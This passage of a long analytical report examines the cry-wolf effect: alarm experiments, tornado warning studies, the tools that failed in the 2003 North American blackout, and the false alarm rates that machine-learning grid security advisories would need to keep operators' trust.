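4 × PPV points,

because whenever the alarm was true, the check turned a loss of two points into a gain of two. At a PPV of 10%, each block of trials had about 42 alarms, so checking all of them gained about 17 points. But students with PPVs up to 50% completed about 14 fewer orders per block in the other task than similar students who had been unable to check, and those orders were worth 21 points. At a PPV of 50%, checking all of the 53 or so alarms would have gained about 106 points. Checking everything was therefore a very good policy when half the alarms were true and a slightly losing one when a tenth were. (The 14 orders are an average over three groups and include time spent checking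 green lights, so the comparison is approximate.)

In the third experiment, students inspected two measurements instead of one, so a check took about 14 seconds rather than about eight. They checked somewhat less overall, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three of 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The fourth experiment went back to the quicker check but added a third task, opening and closing a sequence of valves, which had a much larger effect. At a PPV of 10%, students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 70%, they mostly complied without checking. Checking remained the main response only at PPVs of 30 and 50%.

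Students with extra work ignored more bad alarms, but they also accepted more doubtful green lights, which meant no alarm. In the second experiment, students without the third task checked none of the green lights when 98% were right, but about 40% of them when 93% were right. With the third task, the same drop in NPV raised checking only to about 9%.

These effects may differ in size in real work, because the students could respond to an alarm with a couple of clicks, and no check in a control room is infallible. But the experiments show that the same alarm with the same PPV can produce a strong cry-wolf effect or almost none, depending on whether people can check it and what else they have to do.

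### Tornado warnings

People at home have fewer ways to check a tornado warning. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Meteorologists call this share the false alarm ratio, which equals 1 − PPV and is not the same as the false alarm rate.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used differences in the false-alarm ratio across the United States to explain tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on the area and period used to calculate the ratio. They also estimated that the fall in the national ratio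 over those years had cut deaths by 4% to 11%. False alarms and warning lead times had effects of about the same size, so they concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer tornadoes, or the reverse.

Casualties are an indirect measure, because the data do not show whether the victims ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) therefore asked residents, within a month of a severe storm, what they had done. Those in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The published coefficient implies that the odds of acting were about 18% lower when the ratio was ten percentage points higher. But the county's ratio did not predict how common residents believed false alarms to be. Nearly two thirds rated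 their frequency at one or two on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who had barely noticed them. Perhaps residents had picked up from neighbours the habit of not acting, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some way that the analysis did not capture.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported taking protective action, and those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Too little data alone does not explain the disagreement with Trainor and colleagues. In the first pair of surveys, a ten-point rise in the ratio was associated with about 6% higher odds of acting,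 and the margin of error excludes an 18% fall. But the methods differed, since Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent storm, while the online surveys relied on people's memories of a tornado that may have happened long before.

Other evidence is divided too. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, cited by Lim and colleagues, lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance with winter weather warnings. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents desensitised or complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which concerns flood warnings, calls the effect's existence "still debatable". The casualty estimates are the strongest of these findings because they do not depend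 on people's memory or stated intentions and held up under several definitions of the false alarm ratio. They make a cry-wolf effect among the public likely, though its size remains uncertain.

Residents also receive very few warnings to learn from. The counties in the south-eastern surveys averaged fewer than 13 tornado warnings in five years. A control room operator can see that many alerts in a shift and will form an opinion of the system much sooner.

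### Which conditions apply to a grid operator?

Grid operators, like air traffic controllers, have information independent of the alarm. They watch flows and voltages all day, know which lines are heavily loaded, and can often rerun a study. They can use contingency analysis to test a warning like the earlier one about parallel lines. If an advisory picks out a dangerous combination of failures, the operator or an engineer can simulate that combination in full. Operators who can check alerts in these ways will probably keep investigating them even if most turn out to be false.

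An advisory is harder to check if it predicts that a line will trip within the hour, or gives a risk score with no stated cause. Contingency analysis does not estimate how likely a trip is, and the operator might look at the weather or the line's recent history and still be unable to tell a true warning from a false one. The students who could not inspect their containers were in a similar position. Developers want machine learning partly to find dangers that operators and existing software overlook, so the most valuable warnings may well be the hardest to check. The controllers complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualise, which suggests that experience and constant monitoring would not fully solve this problem.

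A check may also be less independent than it looks. If the advisory and the contingency analysis both use data from the same state estimator, a wrongly recorded switch position can cause errors in both, and the analysis will appear to confirm the advisory. Operators would do better to compare the warning with a direct measurement or telephone the substation.

Checking helps only if it finishes in time to act. The rise from eight to 14 seconds made little difference to the students, but neither figure is much of a guide to a grid study that takes minutes or requires an engineer who has gone home (a later section estimates the burden such checks would place on a control room). Operators who cannot finish a check in time must again choose between complying with the alarm and ignoring it.

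Workload probably varies more from shift to shift than any other condition. An operator may investigate every warning on a quiet night, but in a storm the same operator also has tripping lines, ringing telephones and crews to deal with. The fourth experiment suggests that they would then dismiss the least reliable alarms and double-check less often when there is no alarm. Danger is more common in a storm, so if the advisory's hit rate and false alarm rate hold steady, its PPV rises, which helps when operators have less time to check its alarms. But an operator who formed an opinion of the tool over months of quiet shifts may not allow for this, and a machine-learning tool may make more errors in unusual conditions.

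The consequences of missing a true alarm push operators towards responding. The students leaned towards caution even when both errors carried the same penalty, and an operator who ignores a true warning may be blamed for a blackout. Fear of blame can also keep a bad alarm in service. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe air traffic supervisors and controllers as reluctant to suppress nuisance alerts, in case an accident followed and someone questioned the decision. Grid operators in the same position might keep acknowledging a poor advisory out of prudence, so a log full of acknowledgements would be weak evidence that they found it credible.

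Operators' responses also depend on whether they can understand why a false alarm occurred. The drivers in Lees and Lee's simulator lost trust in random warnings but not in unneeded ones with a visible cause, and the West African controllers knew that closing an aircraft's flight record early could set off a conflict alert. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that issue public warnings to be open about such errors, because openness can reduce scepticism. About 41% of tornado survey respondents described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, and 35% described it as a warning without good cause. Trainor and colleagues got contradictory results when they tested whether this distinction affected people's perceptions of how common false alarms were.

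If a grid advisory came with an explanation such as "this warning depends on a transformer reading that has been stuck since noon," an operator could discount that alert without dismissing the others. The benefit would probably not last if nobody repaired the fault. In one recording from the FAA study, a pilot asks why an approach flown as published sets off low-altitude alerts. The controller replies that the warning system is programmed with the wrong altitudes, that controllers have to pass the alerts on anyway, and that it is unclear whether anyone will ever correct the altitudes. A controller who knows this can quickly dismiss the alert, and might also dismiss it when an aircraft on that approach really is too low.

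## How did grid operators come to distrust their analysis tools?

Grid control rooms have also kept tools with known faults in service for years. The best-documented case is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's 345-kilovolt lines touched overgrown trees and tripped, although none was loaded above its emergency rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and at 16:06 a fourth line overloaded and tripped, setting off the cascade.

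FirstEnergy and its reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), had about an hour to see the danger and deliberately cut power to some customers. They didn't, partly because three of their tools gave them no help. Only one of these failures looks much like a case of operators distrusting a tool.

### Contingency analysis that nobody consulted

FirstEnergy told the investigators that it had experienced problems with the automatic operation of its contingency analysis since installing the system in 1995. Operators and engineers therefore ran the program by hand, and the company expected them to do so whenever they had questions about the state of the grid. The Task Force concluded from interviews with staff that the program was "likely running but not consulted" at any point that afternoon. The main text of its report states more definitely that FirstEnergy performed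 no contingency analysis after losing a large generator at 13:31 or after the first line tripped at 15:05, and that it did not routinely conduct such studies.

A study would have been useful only if an operator ran it within a short period. The investigators' simulations indicate that the grid could withstand any one of more than 800 contingencies until 15:05, so an operator who ran the program at 14:00 should have found nothing wrong. Once the first line had tripped, losing a second one, Hanna-Juniper, would have overloaded another line beyond its emergency limit, and Hanna-Juniper tripped 27 minutes after the first line.

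An operator needed a reason to run a study in those 27 minutes, and the obvious one would have been an alarm reporting the first trip. But FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working about 50 minutes before that trip. The company ran the study program manually because the automatic version was troublesome, so operators depended on the alarms to know when to run it.

This was disuse after poor experience, but it may not have been a cry-wolf effect. "Problems" could mean false warnings, failures to solve or crashes, and the Task Force does not specify which. The disuse was also a company-wide practice, whereas the laboratory studies measured how individuals responded to alarms they had heard.

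### Silence from a dead alarm processor

The alarm software stalled while processing an alarm shortly after 14:14, and new data piled up behind the stalled process. At 14:41 the server running it failed, and the software, still stalled, moved to a backup server, which failed at 14:54. Automatic pages alerted the computer support staff to both failures, but they did not tell the operators. They restarted the main server at 15:08, saw that all the expected processes were running and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and the system had no alarm for its own failure.

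Other people tried to warn FirstEnergy by telephone. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, asked about a shared line that had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and the operator replied that without any alarms they saw no problem. From about 15:35, power stations reported voltage spikes, and one operator suggested that it was "somebody else's problem". An operator finally told the support staff at 15:42 that nothing on the computers seemed to be updating.

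This is nearly the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. The operators wrongly trusted the absence of alarms. Cross-checking made matters worse, because they compared true reports from outside with outdated information on their own screens and believed the screens.

It also seems to contradict the laboratory finding that people stop relying on an aid that misses events. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and one employee with experience as an operator told the investigators that such failures were not unusual and that this one had not surprised him. However, the students in the gauge experiment knew in advance that their aid missed failures, and they got feedback after every trial. FirstEnergy's operators had presumably seen far more hours of correct silence than of failure, and a stalled alarm system looks the same as one with nothing to report. They might have had a fair idea of the system's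 average NPV from experience, but they could not have known from it that the hit rate had just fallen to zero.

### A state estimator without the right data

MISO's state estimator should have given the coordinator a separate view of the danger. At about 12:15 it produced a result with an unacceptably large error, because its model showed an Indiana line as in service when it was out. An analyst corrected the line's status and had good results from both the estimator and the contingency analysis by 13:07. To work on the problem, he had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before he went to lunch.

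Staff noticed at about 14:40 that the estimator was not running automatically. By then another line had tripped in southern Ohio, and the estimator could not solve because MISO's model had no automatic link to that line's status. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the line was in service. Staff learned by telephone at about 15:29 that it was out, and they had a contingency analysis at 15:41, as the third FirstEnergy line tripped. The estimator resumed automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

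Bad input data was therefore only part of the cause. If the trigger had been on, staff might have noticed the second failure soon after the line tripped at 14:02. The repair took about an hour once they began, so they could have had a working analysis around 15:05, in time to see what losing Hanna-Juniper would do.

MISO's problem was that its estimator was unavailable, and the staff worked to restore it, which doesn't suggest that they distrusted it. But the estimator missed about 18 scheduled runs before anyone noticed, so the staff probably weren't depending on it from minute to minute. MISO regarded both programs as still under development.

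| Tool | What happened | Type of failure | Could earlier false alarms explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's contingency analysis | Staff ran it only by hand, and apparently nobody consulted it | Disuse after poor experience | Possibly, but the type of trouble is unknown |
| FirstEnergy's alarm processor | It stalled, and operators took its silence to mean that all was well | Misplaced reliance | No |
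| MISO's state estimator | An analyst left it switched off, and then it could not solve with wrong data | Unavailability | No |

### Were there true alarms that operators ignored?

The clearest sign of a cry-wolf effect would be operators hearing a true alarm and disregarding it. Some alarms did reach people that afternoon. When the Hanna-Juniper line tripped at 15:32, the resulting overload set off alarms at MISO, and its operators phoned FirstEnergy about four minutes later.

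AEP also acted on a warning from its contingency analysis, which showed at about 15:33 that losing one line would overload another. It asked PJM, its reliability coordinator, to arrange a 350-megawatt reduction in power transfers. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 megawatts, so the operators tried to confirm why this one was so large before carrying it out. The line tripped at 15:41, before they had finished checking. According to the investigators' modelling, the reduction would have done little good anyway.

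MISO did miss some true alarms. Its system registered when circuit breakers opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. MISO learned only that evening that the first line had tripped. Even with a PPV of 100%, operators can miss alarms this way if many arrive at once and each takes effort to interpret. ERCOT (2006) described a similar problem. Operators overwhelmed by information during a complex disturbance may stop relying on the alarm processor and telephone other companies' operators instead, which takes time and can still leave them with the wrong explanation.

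One detail could point to a cry-wolf effect. The Task Force states in one place that MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, but elsewhere that the tool was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. If the first statement is right, operators faced a list so long that a few serious cases would have been hard to find. However, there is no count of how many of the listed violations were wrong, or of how many similar lists operators had already seen.

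No false alarm rate or PPV seems to have been published for FirstEnergy's contingency analysis or any other utility's from the period. To measure either, researchers would need saved alerts, corrected data to recalculate each case, and an agreed definition of danger. To link the results to distrust, they would also need records of what operators did after each alert. Without such figures, nobody can say whether grid operators' alarms were more or less reliable than air traffic controllers'. The cry-wolf account of the grid's history is therefore an analogy, and a fairly weak one for 2003.

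### Rival explanations

The Task Force identified four groups of causes: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its inadequate awareness of what was happening, its failure to trim trees, and weak support from the reliability coordinators. None of these is disbelief in the tools.

Missing procedures account for much of what happened inside the control room. FirstEnergy had no procedure for telling operators whether their monitoring tools were working, or for testing those tools properly after a repair. Either might have exposed the failed alarm processor by 15:08. Better training could have helped the operators see how the telephone calls were related. They had learned mainly on the job, had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator practice for emergencies. NERC's investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, lists poor operator training and inadequate tools for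 visualising the grid among the deficiencies that earlier blackouts had revealed.

The way FirstEnergy organised its staff also mattered. The operator responsible for voltage worked across the hall from the transmission operator, the two kept separate handwritten logs, and there was no systematic briefing at shift changes. Staff each had some of the clues but rarely shared them.

Poor models can produce what seems like a false alarm even when everyone's software works. FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes for the line that eventually set off the cascade, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. A flow of 1,100 would have exceeded the limit in the other companies' models but reached only 84% of it in FirstEnergy's. At 15:56 PJM warned FirstEnergy that the line was over its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm this, possibly because of the difference in ratings.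 An operator who often received such warnings could come to distrust a neighbour's analysis, although the actual problem was that the companies had not agreed on a rating.

Distrust may also have played a part, because training and procedures cannot explain why FirstEnergy's contingency analysis was not running automatically. FirstEnergy ran it manually because of poor experience with the software, and without a firm routine, nobody had a clear duty to run it. Well before the blackout, FirstEnergy had decided to replace the whole control system, which had last had a major update in 1998, but it had not yet done so.

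### Better tools after 2003

The official response focused on supplying working tools. The Task Force recommended that the industry evaluate and adopt better tools, and a NERC group spent three years surveying those that control rooms already had. NERC's *Real-Time Tools Survey Analysis and Recommendations* (2008) sets out minimum capabilities and best practices, and calls the survey the most comprehensive ever conducted of the industry's practices.

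One of its recommendations was to make five tools mandatory: alarms, telemetry, the state estimator, contingency analysis, and the program that works out from switch positions how the grid is connected. NERC's *RTBPSSG Meeting Notes* (2009) record that the group that took up the proposal decided to require functions instead of naming tools. Its members wanted to leave room for new technology and noted that many smaller companies lacked the staff or expertise to keep models up to date. They also asked why a larger company should suffer because a smaller neighbour lacked the right tools. After people at more than 60 companies commented, the team drafting the standard insisted in NERC (2010) that its project was about capabilities and not "about tools in general". The work eventually contributed to rules on indicating the quality of an analysis, which a later section covers.

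Nobody in this process seems to have treated operators' trust as a separate problem. A 2009 NERC document attributes the loss of awareness in 2003 to failed computers and alarm systems, incomplete tool sets and incorrect data. Fixing these faults may also have been a sensible way to address distrust, if operators had lost confidence because programs failed to solve or gave wrong answers. But the difficulties have persisted. In a presentation, ReliabilityFirst (2023), one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, was still asking companies how they distinguish a data fault from a model fault, how they detect stale data, and when they can no longer rely on their state estimator.

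Operators now appear to use contingency analysis heavily. Anderson and colleagues describe an experienced operator who recognises a familiar pattern in the displays and alarms, forms an explanation, and tests it first mentally and then with the software. The software matters most in unusual conditions, when an operator knows from experience which way a voltage will move but not how far. Assessments usually run five minutes apart, which leaves time to repair the model if a run fails, so failed runs are evidently common enough to plan for.

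Anderson and colleagues also describe operators as sceptical of new technology and as demanding extreme consistency, availability, reliability and accuracy. They contrast this with engineers' enthusiasm for novelty, but the generalisation is broad and they do not measure it. It implies that a learned advisory would need more than a low false alarm rate to be credible, since operators could also lose confidence in one that often went offline or changed its answer from one run to the next. Many American operators come from line crews, substations or naval reactors and are used to judging equipment by how it behaves.

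### What Nordic operators complain about

The most direct recent evidence on operators' attitudes comes from *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026), a questionnaire study of 15 people working for Nordic transmission operators. Respondents considered more automation essential but worried about its reliability, the stress it might cause and the skills it would require. They were hesitant partly because they had dealt with too many tools and with outdated systems.

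Svensson's thesis *Being in Control* (2025) gives more detail on what appears to be the same survey. Nine of the 15 respondents were dissatisfied with their current support tools, and four were satisfied. Six thought the tools improved their overall performance, and six disagreed. Yet nine were optimistic about tools with more automation, and 12 thought such tools would make their work more efficient. At least three respondents must have been both dissatisfied with their current tools and optimistic about more automated ones, so bad experience had not turned all the dissatisfied respondents against automation.

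In their written answers, respondents mentioned bugs that take too long to fix, new systems that arrive without a proper introduction, and tools designed for a different kind of power system. One was frustrated by systems that "spit out the wrong answers or stop working when we rely on them", and thought operators would accept more automation if it were more reliable. Wrong answers could include false alarms, but this person did not say so. The complaint closest to the cry-wolf problem was that the control system gives many events the same priority, making it hard to know which ones need a reaction. That is mainly a problem of nuisance alarms and poor ranking.

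Fifteen answers are too few to establish how common these views are. Svensson distributed the questionnaire through a contact at each company and could not determine how many people received it. People with complaints may also have been more likely to reply. Many of the tools balance supply and demand or calculate trading capacity, and do not issue warnings. The survey recorded opinions, so it cannot show whether anyone had ignored a true alarm. One analyst did describe a change in behaviour, saying that staff double-check everything and that it would be preferable to calculate once and trust the result. This resembles the over-checking by Manzey's students, although the analyst did not say which errors, if any, had led to the habit.

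## How low would an advisory's false alarm rate have to be?

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists six things that control-room staff require of a new tool. One is enough accuracy for users to develop and keep trust in it, but the paper gives no figure. The accuracy needed depends on how rare danger is, how many conditions the tool assesses in a day and how serious its mistakes are, so even a tiny false alarm rate can be far too high.

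### From error rates to PPV

Let b be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. Of all assessed conditions, a share bH are dangerous and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − b)F are safe and raise one anyway, which gives

PPV = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

Solving for F gives the highest false alarm rate that still achieves a chosen PPV:

F = [b / (1 − b)] × H × [(1 − PPV) / PPV]

Suppose a learned advisory gives one verdict on the whole grid every five minutes, or 288 a day. Danger is present in 0.1% of these assessments, the tool catches 95% of it, and the false alarm rate is 1%. The daily counts are then

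- true alarms: 288 × 0.001 × 0.95 ≈ 0.27
- false alarms: 288 × 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9

Operators would get about 22 alarms a week, two of them true, for a PPV of about 9%. A vendor could still truthfully say the tool is right 99% of the time.

To reach a PPV of 50%, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.095%, or one false alarm every three or four days. It would have to fall to about 0.041% for a PPV of 70%, and to about 0.011% for 90%. If the false alarm rate stayed the same, even a perfect hit rate would raise the PPV only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

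The base rate matters as much as F. If danger were present 1% of the time, the same tool would have a PPV of 49%, and at 0.01% its PPV would be below 1%. Alarms look good in the laboratory partly because experimenters make danger common. The alerts that had a PPV of 95% in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment would have a PPV of about 2% if danger were present 0.1% of the time and the hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same.

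### Screening a thousand contingencies

Many proposed tools judge each contingency separately. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (2026) describes the standard approach as training one classifier for every contingency. With 1,000 contingencies, a tool would give 288,000 verdicts a day, and a false alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 29 false alarms. That is ten times as many as in the first example, even though the rate is a hundred times lower. At the same rate, a list of 9,000 contingencies, the size of the largest runs today, would produce about 260 false alarms a day.

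The PPV depends on how real dangers are distributed across the list of contingencies. If 0.1% of verdicts concerned real dangers, the PPV would be about 90%, but operators would face some 300 alarms a day. If the grid were in danger 0.1% of the time, and a single contingency were responsible each time, the base rate per verdict would be one in a million and the PPV about 1%. To raise that PPV to 50%, the false alarm rate would also have to be about one in a million.

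These totals are averages, and they hold whether or not the errors are independent. Independent errors would scatter the 29 false alarms over about 27 of the day's 288 runs. But errors often share a cause. If each bad measurement set off false alarms for ten contingencies at once, operators would see about three bursts a day. If one reading stayed wrong, all 29 alarms could be for the same contingency, flagged every five minutes for almost two and a half hours. A display that grouped the repeats would show them as one alarm. The same average could also come from nine days with no false alarms and one with 290.

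Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, tested three learned fault detectors on 9,022 simulated faults, each in a one-second recording. Each detector produced an output every 2.5 milliseconds. After the fault had cleared, between 0.12% and 0.16% of outputs were false alarms, yet 11% to 17% of the recordings contained at least one. These detectors are meant for protective relays, not for advising operators, but the developer of an advisory could mislead operators by quoting only the rate per output. The number of false alarms per shift would be more useful.

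The timing of the errors also matters. The best detector gave false alarms on 0.14% of verdicts after a fault but only 0.006% well before one. If an advisory behaved similarly over minutes and hours, most of its false alarms would follow real disturbances. A major disturbance can already generate hundreds or thousands of alarms, according to Cassiadoro and colleagues.

### When acting on an alarm pays

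Let C be the cost of a needless action and L the loss that acting on a true alarm avoids, after subtracting the cost of the action. The earlier rule for when it pays to comply with an alarm then rearranges to

PPV > C / (C + L)

If changing the output of power stations needlessly costs $10,000 and a justified change saves $1 million, the threshold is 10,000 / 1,010,000, or about 1%. The tool with a PPV of 9% is well above that. Yet people in the experiments, whose payoffs were much less lopsided, began to respond to most alarms only at PPVs between 25% and 70%. An operator who acted on alarms with a PPV of 1% would take 99 needless actions for each useful one, and few people would keep that up. C should also include the harm that each needless action does to the operator's response to the next alarm, which nobody seems to have measured for grid operators.

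L is also easy to overstate. When contingency analysis correctly warns that losing a line would cause a blackout, the blackout happens only if the line trips while the grid is exposed. Sabot and colleagues cite rates of 0.27 faults a year per 100 kilometres of high-voltage line in Finland and 2.5 in France. At the French rate, a 100-kilometre line has about a 0.03% chance of a fault in any given hour. If the fault would cause a $100 million blackout, an hour's protection is worth about $28,500. Subtracting the action's $10,000 cost leaves an L of about $18,500, and the threshold rises to 35%. At the Finnish rate, the protection is worth about $3,100, less than the action costs, so acting would lose money even if every alarm were true.

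A storm makes faults more likely and lowers the threshold again, so an alarm with the same PPV could justify action in one hour but not in the next. Rules can also lower the threshold. Where operators must keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single line, they must act on a real violation even if a fault is unlikely.

### The time it takes to check

Operators can usually check an alarm before acting. If a check costs K and always gives the right answer, it beats ignoring the alarm when PPV × L > K, and it beats acting at once when (1 − PPV) × C > K. Suppose K is $100 for ten minutes of work, C is $10,000 and L is $1 million. Checking is then the best choice at any PPV between 0.01% and 99%, so the cost of checking should rarely be an obstacle.

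Time is more of a problem. At a PPV of 9%, ten-minute checks would take almost two hours per true alarm. Checking only three alarms a day would take about half an hour, which most control rooms could manage. The 29 daily false alarms from 1,000 contingencies would take nearly five hours, and the 260 from 9,000 contingencies would take 43 hours, more than one person per shift could do. Each check also delays the response. In 2003 FirstEnergy had 27 minutes between losing its first line and its second, and a ten-minute check would have used more than a third of that.

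A computer can do much of this checking before an operator sees anything. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports that a full calculation of one contingency on a 300-bus test grid takes about 12 milliseconds, so recalculating 29 alarms would take about a third of a second. Suppose the calculation confirmed every true alarm and wrongly confirmed one in 20 false ones. A false alarm rate of 1% would then fall to 0.05% for the operator, and the PPV in the first example would rise from 9% to about 66%.

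A learned screen for overloads can therefore have a much higher false alarm rate than operators would tolerate, as long as a full power-flow calculation checks its warnings before operators see them. This check helps less if the screen and the calculation use the same bad data. Checking warnings of instability takes slower simulations, but simulating a few flagged cases is still much quicker than simulating the whole list. A power-flow calculation cannot check a forecast that a line will trip within the hour, so an advisory that made such forecasts would itself need a false alarm rate that operators would tolerate.

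### Error rates in published tests

Published error rates for learned security assessment come mostly from research on simulated grids. Three papers from autumn 2026 give enough detail to calculate or estimate a PPV.

Cerar, Sodin and colleagues (2026), in *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening*, built a tool that estimates how long a fault could last before generators fell out of step, based on similar grid conditions that had already been simulated. It refers a condition for full simulation if the shortest estimate is below a limit, or if the tool has no comparable case for some contingency. They tested it on 21,783 synthetic conditions of a 39-bus grid, with limits of 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds.

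In *Data-Optimized Contingency Screening*, Salako, Osikomaiya and Olamiju (2026) trained classifiers to sort contingencies on a 30-bus grid into safe, moderate and severe. Their best classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), found 95% of the severe cases, and 98% of the cases it labeled severe were in fact severe.

*A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts whether a fault will make the grid unstable. On new operating conditions of two grids used in its training, its median accuracy was 92.9% and 91.5%, and it caught 97.5% and 89.5% of unstable cases, respectively. These figures and the number of unstable cases imply a combined false alarm rate of roughly 8% to 15%.

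The last column of the table recalculates each PPV for a danger present 0.1% of the time.

| Test | Dangerous share of cases | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV in the test | PPV at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerar and colleagues, 100 ms | 2.4% | 70% | 0.14% | 92% | 33% |
| Cerar and colleagues, 150 ms | 10% | 91% | 1.4% | 88% | 6% |
| Cerar and colleagues, 200 ms | 27% | 94% | 2.6% | 93% | 4% |
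| Salako and colleagues, 30-bus grid | 1.1% | 95% | 0.02% | 98% | 82% |
| *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* | 61% | 93–96% | 8–15% | over 90% | about 1% |

All five PPVs look excellent in the tests, but four fall to a third or less when danger is rare. The exception, from Salako and colleagues, deserves some suspicion. They held back a fifth of their data for testing, which would have contained about 52 severe cases, so the 98% probably reflects a single false alarm. Their classifier also appears to have received the post-outage flows and voltages from which they had computed the severity score. A screening tool is useful because it avoids calculating those values, so it would have to predict severity without them, which is harder.

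The neural network also shows that a high hit rate can make a tool look better than it is. On a third grid, for which its training data had no stable examples, it caught practically 100% of the unstable cases, but only because it predicted instability almost every time, and its accuracy was 68%.

Few test sets have a realistic base rate. In *A Benchmark Graph Dataset for Transient Stability Assessment* (2026), between 27% and 73% of cases are unstable, depending on where the fault occurs. *Learning to Test* (2026) uses a benchmark in which 42% of cases are unstable, though it resamples the data to make that 5% for its reference condition. Overloads occur in 4% to 63% of cases on Manoharan's three grids. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) notes that earlier probabilistic studies gave little attention to instability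 with a probability below 1%.

Researchers have good reasons to fill their datasets with dangerous cases, since a classifier needs examples of danger to learn from. *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (2025) gathers cases near the boundary between secure and insecure, where classification is hardest. The hit rate and false alarm rate do not depend directly on the base rate, so a test set with many dangerous cases can still measure them. But the false alarm rate depends on which safe cases the set includes. A tool tested mainly on borderline cases may give fewer false alarms in ordinary operation, so some of the recalculated PPVs could be too low. They could also be too high if real grids present conditions that the simulations left out.

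Cerar and colleagues also used 4,393 real hourly conditions that the Slovenian transmission operator recorded over about seven months. With the 100-millisecond limit, none was dangerous. If the hours were independent, which they are not, this would put the base rate below about 0.07%, so 0.1% is not an extreme assumption. But the base rate depends heavily on how danger is defined. With a limit of 150 milliseconds, 15% of the same conditions counted as dangerous, and with 200 milliseconds, 62% did.

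The tool did much worse on these data. At the 100-millisecond limit, it referred 40% of conditions for simulation. In every case, this was because it found no comparable case with the same switch positions for at least one contingency, even though the test let it use conditions recorded later as well as earlier. At 150 milliseconds, it referred 51% of conditions, and only about 27% of those were dangerous. A computer could run the extra simulations, but operators who received the referrals as alerts would keep getting needless ones.

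Other papers don't report enough to calculate a PPV. *PowerGNN* (2025) gives 93.7% agreement with the correct list of security violations, but this figure doesn't separate false alarms from misses. *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (2026) gives a 98% hit rate for voltage violations, but a hit rate doesn't count false alarms. Terms also vary. In *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, a "false positive" is an insecure condition classified as secure, which an operator would call a miss.

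### What fewer false alarms cost in misses

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. If a tool gives a correct probability of danger for each condition, sounding the alarm whenever that probability exceeds C / (C + L) minimizes expected loss. If L is 100 times C, the threshold is again about 1%. The average PPV will be higher than that, because most of the dangerous conditions score well above the threshold.

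The table shows the tool from the first example at different thresholds. The figures are based on the same bell-curve assumption as the earlier threshold example, with a d′ of about 4. About 105 assessments a year are dangerous.

| PPV | False alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms a year | Dangerous conditions missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 95% | 1,050 | 5 |
| 15% | 0.5% | 92% | 540 | 8 |
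| 50% | 0.08% | 79% | 83 | 22 |
| 70% | 0.03% | 71% | 32 | 31 |
| 90% | 0.006% | 55% | 6 | 47 |

The second row is the best setting when a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless action. Raising the PPV from 9% to 50% removes about 58 false alarms for each extra miss, while raising it from 70% to 90% removes fewer than two. The earlier calculation, which gave an F of 0.095% for a PPV of 50%, assumed that the hit rate would stay at 95%. That would take a better tool, not just a higher threshold.

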